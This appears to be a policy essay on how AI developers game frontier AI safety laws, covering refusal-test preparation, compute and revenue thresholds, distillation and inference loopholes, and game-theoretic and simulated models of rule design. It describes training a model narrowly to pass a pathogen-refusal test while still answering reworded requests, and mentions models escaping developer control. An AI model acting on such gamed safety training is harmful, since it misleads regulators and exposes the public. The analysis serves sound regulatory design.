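# How regulators and AI developers game safety rules, and how to design rules that hold up

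## What a compliance game is and who plays it in AI

AI safety rules are laws and public commitments under which the companies that train the most capable AI models must look for serious dangers, guard against them and report on both. The dangers lawmakers have in mind include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. A rule changes the incentives of the company it covers, the outside auditor that checks the company, and the regulator, and each then adjusts to the other two. This is a compliance game, a situation in which the best choice for each of the three depends on what the others do. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such situations, offers a way to work out where the adjustments end.

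### One test, two ways to pass it

Suppose a law lets a developer (a company that trains or releases AI models) put a model on the market once it refuses at least 95 of 100 test requests for help in making a pathogen more dangerous. The developer knows roughly what the requests look like. It could spend three months making the model safer by removing dangerous material from the training data and training the model to refuse such requests across many phrasings and languages. Or it could spend a week writing a few thousand requests that resemble the test and training the model to refuse those. Either way, the model refuses 97 of the 100 test requests. But the second model gives a usable answer when a user words the request in an unusual way, and the first does not.

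Safe conduct means making the model less likely to hurt anyone. Formal compliance means satisfying the text of the rule, which a score of 97 does whether it came from the three months of work or the week of test preparation. The week of test preparation is gaming, which means meeting the letter or the measure of a rule while defeating its purpose. A developer that skips the test or invents the score commits an open violation. A developer can also act safely without complying. If it does the three months of work but forgets to file the result, it has broken the law without endangering anyone, and an authority that only counts filings will penalise it while passing the developer that gamed the test.

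The distinction matters in court because a regulator can point to a missing test or a false number as evidence of a violation, but may have nothing to charge when a developer games the rule. What counts as a violation depends on how the legislature drafted the rule. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, the published document that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do about them. The week of preparation could be a violation if the developer's framework promised tests on unseen questions, but would break no promise if it didn't. From January 2027, Illinois will prohibit material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), so a developer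 that advertised its 97 as proof of safety, knowing how it got the score, would be taking a legal risk there.

### The players

The developer wants to release early, spend little on proving compliance and keep its customers. A disaster caused by its model would hurt it too, though it would bear only part of the harm. It can see nearly everything that matters, including the training data, the failed tests and the versions it never released.

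An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims or systems and has no public powers of its own. It wants its fee, next year's contract and a reputation for competence. How much it can examine depends on the access the developer gives it. The European Union's Code of Practice, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Access may also extend to the model's written-out reasoning and to a version with little refusal training, where security allows. An auditor with two days and the public version would learn little more than a customer could. Even with good access, auditing involves judgement. During the debate in Illinois, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the state would be asking private actors for "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation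 bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

A private regulator is a licensed private body that oversees developers against targets set by government. It would want fees too, but it would also want to keep its licence, and it could make access a condition of its approval. No current AI regime has one. The closest equivalent is California's new class of independent verification organisations, auditors that a state agency will designate as expert. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire these organisations or give the organisations power to order developers to do anything.

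The regulator is the public authority that sets, checks or enforces the rules. Its staff want to prevent disasters, but also to avoid blame and stay within a budget. Developers write most of what they see. New York's new AI office, for example, will receive incident reports and quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk from the companies. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says the public can also report suspected incidents, which gives the office a source that developers do not control. Employees are another such source, which is why the American and European rules protect whistleblowers.

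The legislature moves first and seldom moves again. Its members want to protect the public, win re-election and keep investment at home, and they depend on testimony, the press and whatever the regulator passes on. They too are suspected of serving private interests. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's law, he said that many in Congress are "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry. He was arguing for his own bill, but a rule designer should still allow for the possibility that he is right. Each player from the developer to the legislature knows less about the model and has more legal power than the one before, and this mismatch causes most of the trouble in compliance games.

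### A game with numbers

Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the arms-control debates of the 1960s and later applied the same models to auditing and environmental monitoring. The invented case reduces to two players with two choices each. All figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars. Making the model safer costs the developer 10, and preparing it for the test costs 2. The regulator can accept the score or spend 3 on a surprise test with fresh questions, which always exposes a model that the developer only prepared for the test. Exposure costs the developer a further 40 in delayed sales. If a prepared model is released without the surprise test, the regulator counts the expected harm and blame as a loss of 30. A payoff is what a player ends up with under a given combination of choices. Each cell below gives the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second.

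| | Regulator accepts the score | Regulator runs a surprise test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer makes the model safer | −10, 0 | −10, −3 |
| Developer prepares the model for the test | −2, −30 | −42, −3 |

If the regulator always accepts the score, the developer prepares the model, losing 2 instead of 10. A regulator that expects this runs the surprise test, losing 3 instead of 30. A developer that expects the surprise test makes its model safer, losing 10 instead of 42. But a regulator that is sure the model is safe accepts the score to avoid losing 3 on the test, which again gives the developer a reason to prepare the model. So none of the four cells is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice.

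The game still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses between its actions at random with set probabilities. If the regulator tests with probability q, preparing the model costs the developer 2 + 40q on average, which equals the 10 it would spend on safety when q is 0.2. If the developer prepares the model with probability p, the regulator loses 30p on average by accepting the score, which equals the 3 it would spend on a test when p is 0.1. So the regulator tests one release in five, the developer games one release in ten, and neither can do better by changing its own rate. The 10% can also describe an industry in which one developer in ten games the rules and the regulator cannot tell which one. The regulator loses 3 per release on average, and some dangerous models are released.

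The regulator can improve on this through commitment, which means binding itself in advance to a policy that it may later prefer to drop. Suppose it announces that it will test 25% of releases, chosen by lot, and cannot back out. Preparing the model now costs the developer 2 + 0.25 × 40 = 12 on average, so it spends 10 on safety instead. The regulator's average cost falls from 3 to 0.75, and no merely prepared model reaches the public. The regulator tests only slightly more often than before, and the gain comes from moving first in a way that the developer believes. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in their survey *Inspection games* and regard it as a natural fit for inspection problems.

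Backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, shows why it matters whether the announcement binds the regulator. If it does, the developer moves last. It makes the model safer at any rate above 20% and prepares the model at any rate below. The regulator anticipates this and announces a rate a little over 20%. If the announcement does not bind, the regulator in effect moves last. When it believes the model is safe, it would rather keep the 3. The developer can see this, so the announcement changes nothing. An agency with a shrinking budget and a long run of clean results is in this position.

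The example makes the regulator's job easier than it is in practice. Its surprise test never misses, though real tests do. It also assumes that both sides know all the numbers, when only the developer knows what safety work costs. Finally, the law in the example lets the regulator delay a release if a model fails the surprise test, but the American state laws described below include no such test by the state before release.

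### Bending a measure and standing next to a line

The week of test preparation is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The score indicated something about the model's general behaviour until the developer worked to raise it.

Firms can also game legal rules while reporting accurate figures. Rules set thresholds in revenue, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or days, and a firm can arrange its affairs to fall just on the side that suits it. If the heaviest duties begin above $500 million in yearly revenue, a developer can delay a contract until January and truthfully report $495 million instead of $505 million, though its models are just as dangerous. Firms can game deadlines too. California's deadline for reporting an incident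 runs from when the developer discovers it, which favours a developer that is slow to conclude that one occurred. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York's reporting period can start as soon as the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

The remedies also differ. When companies game a test, a regulator can use new or secret questions. It cannot keep a revenue threshold secret, because companies are entitled to know whether a law covers them, so the rule's designer has to move the threshold or close off the ways around it.

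### The rules as they stand

The following regimes matter most for large developers as of early December 2026. None is a US federal statute. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so these states' laws come close to a national standard.

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of the largest models have additional safety duties. The Act's Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the part on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies. The signatories' commitments have applied since August 2025, and according to Kodama and Chen, the European Commission starts enforcement in August 2026.

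California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up the independent verification organisations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the responsible agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating the organisations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported.

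New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as closer to California's SB 53 than the earlier text was. The two laws impose similar duties, but New York's requires faster incident reports and registration by large developers. The state has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. New York has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

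Governor Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require a yearly outside audit, a requirement that takes effect in 2028 according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports also start in 2028. Only a few provisions, including the ban on false statements, begin in January 2027.

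The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary two-page commitment that President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

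These regimes differ most in where the evidence comes from.

| Regime | Self-report by the developer | Outside audit | Public inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Incident reports, risk documentation | External evaluators for new models, with an exception for models similar to safe ones | The EU's AI Office can request access to evaluate models |
| California SB 53 | Framework, incident reports, risk summaries | Not required | None |
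| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None added | Voluntary | None; the state vets auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework, incident reports, risk summaries | Sources conflict | Evaluations by the Binghamton centre |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, incident reports | Yearly from 2028 | None |
| White House accord | Internal controls, reports to the board | Auditor chosen by each company | None |

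The sources on New York conflict over a single audit. WTOP News reported that developers there need one when they first grow large enough for the law to cover them, but National Law Review's guide lists no audit among the duties and mentions third-party evaluation only as a subject that the safety framework must address. The accord's audits also carry less weight than the table may suggest, because the text names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Most of these authorities still accept the score, as in the left-hand column of the worked example. Illinois' compulsory audits are more than a year away, and it is not yet clear whether New York's centre will get the access it needs to run its own tests.

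Anyone who designs a compliance scheme, or has to judge one, faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Which developers and which models the rules cover.
2. Which tests a developer must pass.
3. How far developers may write their own safety rules.
4. How large the penalties are and how often the regulator inspects.
5. When repeated audits take place, and how much a developer's past conduct counts.
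6. Who audits, and who pays the auditor.
7. Whether to license private regulators, and what to reward them for.
8. How to get developers to look for problems and report what they find.
9. Who watches the regulator.

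## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A coverage threshold is the line above which a safety rule applies. Lawmakers need one because many people build or adapt AI models and very few of them could cause a disaster. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the model-sharing website Hugging Face had more than a million models at the end of 2024, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, so lawmakers measure something else that tends to rise with danger. A developer can then lower that measurement without making the model less dangerous.

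### What to measure

Lawmakers and researchers have mainly considered five measures.

| Measure | Attraction | How a developer can get below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training starts | Leave stages out of the count, build on an existing model, or spend the compute after training |
| Development cost | Invoices exist | Replace costly human-written data with cheap machine-written data, or book the spending to another project |
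| Revenue | Accountants already check it | Delay contracts, or sell nothing yet |
| Research spending | It shows ambition before there are any sales | Relabel research as operations, or split it between companies |
| Tested capability | It is closest to the danger | Avoid testing, or test badly |

Training compute has been the most popular measure for deciding which models a rule covers. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models in a fairly predictable way, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, add that outsiders can verify how much compute was used and that a compute threshold spares smaller developers from regulation.

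Covering developers based on the tested capabilities of their models could tie the law more closely to actual risk, but it would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier attempt at a frontier AI law, in September 2024, he asked whether the state should evaluate a system's actual risks instead of counting computations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider the incentive not to look a serious flaw, since the public relies on developers' own research for much of what it knows about the risks. They also point out that researchers still disagree about which abilities should count and how to measure them.

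### The lines in current law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts the stricter duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, and it can change the threshold without a new Act. According to an explanatory recital, the compute total includes pretraining (the long first stage of training on general data), fine-tuning (later training on selected data) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that other models write). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. About 20 models appeared to be above the threshold at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

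A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider with its own duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute. A company that uses 30% would normally stay below the threshold, even though that is a great deal of further training.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure, and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of California's law. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The revenue total covers the preceding calendar year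 and includes affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the same two figures for New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the compute threshold for Illinois, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the revenue threshold. The definition of an affiliate in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's word for word.

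New York's bill first defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, because most AI developers do not yet have much revenue, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. A later amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A start-up with $2 billion from investors, a huge training run and no product would have been a large developer under the bill but is not one under the final law. The State Senate's bill text also covered any model that a developer made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) from a model above the threshold for coverage. The final law adopts California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports,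 and that definition does not mention distillation.

### More capability from less counted compute

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that can make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its official training compute. Developers also use all four for ordinary engineering reasons.

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer with a model that took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train might want a better one. Training it from scratch would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ and cross the American threshold. Putting a further 5 × 10²⁵ into the old model would bring the total to the same figure, but a law that counts only the initial training run would not cover the result. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, left open whether fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 would have counted it only for models already above the threshold. California's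 present law and the EU Act both count it, so a developer can no longer avoid them this way without misreporting its compute.

Counting all fine-tuning would be burdensome because people do it constantly, typically with less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only once it adds up to 15% of the original training compute. They derive this threshold from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, in which a model's prediction error was roughly proportional to compute^(−0.15). Random variation in the error was about 1%, so they treat an improvement as real only if it is at least 2%. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

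The 15% rule looks weaker now than it did on scaling data from 2022. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates that training after the first stage already took 10 to 20% of a model's compute by 2025 and that this share would grow, so the cut-off falls within the range of normal practice. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1% of the pretraining compute, and a rule based on average gains will miss methods like this.

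Distillation, the main form of model reuse, saves much more compute. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They found similar savings in reinforcement learning, where developers can use a trained system to speed up the training of a new one. One method needed 9.6 times fewer steps to match a system trained from scratch. Another reduced training by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new system only had to match the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better.

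A developer could use distillation to hide its strongest model. It trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, never releases it, and sells a student that took 3 × 10²⁵. California's law deals with part of the problem. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above the compute threshold, whether or not it releases the model, and a large frontier developer must also assess the risks of using the model internally. But the student is below the threshold, so the company does not have to publish a transparency report when it sells the student. The state also has to find out that the teacher exists before it can enforce the rules that apply to it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for up to a tenfold saving when calculating a reused model's compute. This would treat some weak students as strong, and the estimates behind the factor come from experiments designed for other purposes.

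Model expansion means enlarging a trained model, for example by adding layers, and then training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. With a 20% saving, a model that would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from scratch takes 1.2 × 10²⁶, still above the American threshold of 10²⁶. With a 76% saving, it takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold.

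The last technique shifts compute from training to inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Many models give better answers when they have more compute to work through a problem. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many larger models in maths and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

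The EU Act leaves inference out of its compute total, and California's definition mentions only training and modification. Inference would be difficult to add because the amount depends on what users do after release, and the developer should already know by then whether the law applies. The expense of inference offers some protection, because a developer that relies on it pays again for every answer, while training is a one-time cost. Relying on inference is therefore an unattractive way to serve millions of customers. A well-funded attacker may need only one good answer, so the expense would deter it much less.

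### What goes into the count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for keeping such accounts.

1. Count all the compute and technical costs of a project, including failed runs, discarded versions, data preparation and teacher models.
2. Leave out what other people spent on open models and data that the developer got for free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.
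4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for example when the developer has used another company's closed model.
5. Require an itemised report that others can audit, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate lines for cost and compute, and apply the rules to a project that crosses either one.
7. Update the lines and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

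Of these rules, industry disputes the one about counting everything. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends counting only end-to-end training and excluding repeated computations and abandoned branches. Casper and colleagues reply that developers could then move much of a project into the excluded categories. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure excluded the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, whose costs the company had not published. As far as anyone knows, DeepSeek was not trying to stay below a legal threshold, but the case shows how far a narrow count can be from the full one.

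The exemptions create their own loopholes. A developer could publish a half-finished model, call it an open resource and continue training it with the count reset to zero. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues would still count anything the same developer released within roughly the previous six months. They also want a written justification that an auditor can check, because a developer could present ordinary training as safety work.

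The states have not followed the advice to let either threshold trigger coverage on its own. New York's original bill covered a model only if it exceeded both 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in compute costs, and all three state laws now apply their heaviest duties only to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds. A developer can therefore escape those duties by getting below either threshold, whereas under Casper and colleagues' rule it would have to get below both.

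In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for later work, made up of 0.8 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and 1.2 × 10²⁵ for generating synthetic data.

| What the regulator counts | Total FLOP | Position against a 10²⁶ line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in California's text | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | Below |
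| The same plus synthetic data, as in the EU recital | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above |

Every row describes the same model. California's definition does not mention synthetic data. A court might decide that generating it is part of the original training run, but until then the developer can reasonably argue that the law does not apply. The EU would cover this model however the compute is counted, because its threshold is ten times lower. If California did count synthetic data and also exempted pure safety work, the developer would have to mislabel half of its later work as safety training to get back down to the threshold. An auditor with an itemised report would have a fair chance of noticing.

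### Evasion and thrift

A regulator that sees a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP cannot tell from that number why the developer stopped there. Compute is expensive, and developers try to use less of it whether or not there is a law. The policy writer Dean Ball centred his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, on this point. He argued that companies generally want to grow, so staying small to avoid a rule based on company size works against their interests, while a compute threshold rewards them for a saving they already wanted to make. He pointed to a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after its release with about one eighteenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

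Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025, because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. OpenAI probably did this to save compute rather than to avoid regulation, since no state had yet enacted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations when GPT-5 came out that August.

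If there were many models, it would be easier to tell whether developers use less compute to save money or to avoid the law. If they are only saving money, compute should fall everywhere, regardless of where the legal threshold is. If they are avoiding the law, models should pile up just below the threshold, which economists call bunching, and be scarce just above it. Nobody could run this test on American AI law at present because only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Crowell & Moring.

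For the design of the rule, the motive matters less than the fact that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. As methods improve, models below the threshold can do what only models above it could do a few years earlier. Meanwhile, compute gets cheaper and more developers cross the threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering many models that are no longer at the frontier and missing some efficient ones that are dangerous. Ball saw no good solution. Raising the threshold would leave only the largest companies under the law while smaller ones caught up with less compute, and keeping it would eventually bring in much of the industry.

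From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can act on the recommendation, so a revision could easily take longer than developing a new model.

### Drawing the line around companies

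Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules at the level of the company. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending makes it harder for a developer to escape the rule by moving an invoice from December to January.

They argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and a legislator can follow those firms' budgets more easily than changes in training methods. A company-wide rule also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, because a developer could report any major new capabilities at regular intervals, however it divides up its products. Some dangers also do not come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems,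 or a foreign government might steal a training method. One model might be a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology, while a weaker model in the same company has that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

A developer could divide its research among several firms so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have handled such restructuring before. Banking law has tests for common control, labour law can treat connected firms as a single employer, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. They also expect a sham division to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. The affiliate clauses in California and Illinois apply the same idea to revenue. These clauses depend on control, so an investor that supplies most of a developer's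 money and computers without controlling it may not count as an affiliate.

There is good evidence that firms respond to size limits. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more French firms with 49 employees than with 50. So although companies want to grow, as Ball points out, some will stay small if the next employee brings enough new duties.

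I expect less bunching at a revenue line in AI than at the French employment line, at least among the fastest-growing firms. A French workshop can stay below the line by not hiring one person, but a frontier developer whose revenue goes from $300 million to $900 million in a year would have to turn away $400 million in sales. The developer might delay a contract to gain another year, as in the earlier January example, but it is unlikely to stop growing.

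The bigger weakness of company-based rules is that they miss small firms. If they can one day build models that help with biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold will not cover those firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. California's legislature noted the same risk in SB 53 and left it for future legislation.

### Whether a clearer line invites more edge-walking

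Casper and colleagues want accounting standards to be clear and tight, and the illustration above shows the problems vague standards can cause. But clear standards also let every developer see exactly how close to the limit it can go. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) uses a computer simulation to test whether firms move closer to the limit when rules are precise enough for software to check.

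The simulation uses invented values for the costs, the harms and the speed at which firms learn, none of them estimated from a real industry. Its results can show that a mechanism is possible under those assumptions, but not how large the effect would be among AI developers.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. Each period, a firm picks one of seven strategies, which range from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies pay and sometimes copy profitable rivals, while customers respond to price, quality and apparent risk. The main measure in He's study, conduct boundary mass, is the share of firms whose actual risk is legal but within 0.045 of the limit. The limit starts at 0.58, so a firm at 0.56 would count at first but one at 0.50 would not. A separate measure, signal boundary mass, tracks how many firms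 appear to be in that band in the regulator's imperfect data. The study separates the two because better data can make clustering more visible even when no firm has moved.

He compared five regimes, running each 30 times. In three of them, the regulator can change the limit or the audit rate. Under the updated rules, it does so when harm or clustering rises, while the learning regulator does so by trial and error. The anti-gaming design adds two features to the updates. A randomised margin makes it harder to predict how close to the limit a firm can go without attracting an audit, and an outcome check triggers a review when there are signs of harm, even if the firm is within the limit. The expected number of audits does not increase. Harm in the table is an abstract index.

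| Regime | Conduct boundary mass | Signal boundary mass | Harm | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rules | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0.223 |
| Computable, fixed rules | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.271 |
| Computable, updated rules | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
| Regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| Anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.211 |

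Under fixed rules, precision moved firms closer to the limit, from 0.367 to 0.411. The regulator's data showed a larger rise, from 0.281 to 0.403, so an agency that saw only its own data would have greatly overestimated the shift in behaviour. Updating the rules reduced harm a little but had almost no effect on clustering, because many firms moved to the new limit. The learning regulator did better on both harm and clustering, but it changed the rules far more often than any other regulator.

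He then removed parts of the anti-gaming design to see which ones mattered, using 12 runs for each version. Harm was 0.177 under the full design. It rose to 0.197 without the outcome check but only to 0.179 without the randomised margin. Conduct boundary mass, the measure of clustering, was 0.383 under the full design, 0.397 without the outcome check and 0.389 without the randomised margin. Removing both features and raising the audit rate by a third resulted in harm of 0.196 and clustering of 0.408, so additional audits were a poor substitute. Even under the full design, about 80% of firms used what He classes as edge strategies. The design's effect on clustering also disappeared when He widened the band from 0.045 to 0.080, although a band that wide includes some firms that are complying comfortably.

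The vague rules produced the lowest harm of all five regimes, slightly below the anti-gaming design. I would not take this as an argument for vague thresholds, because part of the result comes from the assumptions in He's model. There, making a rule computable also speeds up firms' adjustment, makes copying easier and increases the harm from loopholes. Improving only the precision of the regulator's data gave a conduct boundary mass of 0.376, compared with 0.413 for the whole package. The simulation also leaves out courts and lobbying, where developers would have plenty of room to dispute a vague coverage line.

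His more useful suggestion is to keep the limit clear and add a check on outcomes. For AI, this would let a regulator cover a model below the compute threshold when its abilities or incidents resemble those of models above it. The Commission's power to designate models comes close to this, while California's statute has no equivalent. Under his proposal, the check would trigger a review, with notice, reasons and a right to contest the decision, and liability would be automatic only where the law expressly allows it. Some of the evidence would also have to come from outside the developer, through incident reports, whistleblowers or the regulator's own tests. Otherwise the developer could avoid coverage by not testing its model.

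## Choosing the tests a developer must pass

Once a law covers a developer, somebody has to decide what the developer must show about its models. Most of the evidence will be test results, and tests measure some parts of safety much better than others. A regulator can count how many of 100 prepared requests a model refuses, but it can't test requests that nobody has thought of yet. Economists studied this problem long before AI developers faced it, mainly to explain how employers pay their staff.

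### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam. Some teachers cheated. In 1989, one in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

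In the simplest version of the model, an agent (here the developer) divides its effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured task, t₂. The principal (here the regulator) sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays the agent α for each point of x on top of a fixed sum. The agent does some of both tasks without any reward. A developer has reasons of its own to do so, since a disaster would hurt it too. A higher α draws more effort into t₁. If both tasks need the same staff, this makes t₂ more expensive and the agent does less of it. The best α for the two parties together is

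α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of each task. The C terms describe how the agent's costs rise with effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each unit of measured work it adds. The denominator reduces the incentive when the measure is noisy (a high σ²) and the agent dislikes risk (a high r). If the agent doesn't mind risk, the denominator equals 1, and the best incentive is the benefit of a unit of measured work minus the benefit of the unmeasured work it displaces.

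Suppose a developer would, on its own, put 4 engineer-years into the regulator's test and 4 into making its model safer in general. Each engineer-year that the incentive adds to the test takes half an engineer-year away from general safety. The last two columns of the table show the total benefit to the public, before subtracting the developer's costs, for a poor test and a good one. An engineer-year of general safety work is worth 4 in both columns. An engineer-year of work on the test is worth 1 if the test is poor and 3 if it is good.

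| Incentive on the score | Years on the test | Years on general safety | Benefit, poor test | Benefit, good test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 20 | 28 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| Strong | 12 | 0 | 12 | 36 |

The stronger incentive makes the developer work harder in both cases, but with the poor test it leaves the public worse off. The break-even value is 2, because a year on the test displaces half a year of work worth 4. A regulator with a poor test should therefore let less depend on the score, and can let more depend on it as the test improves.

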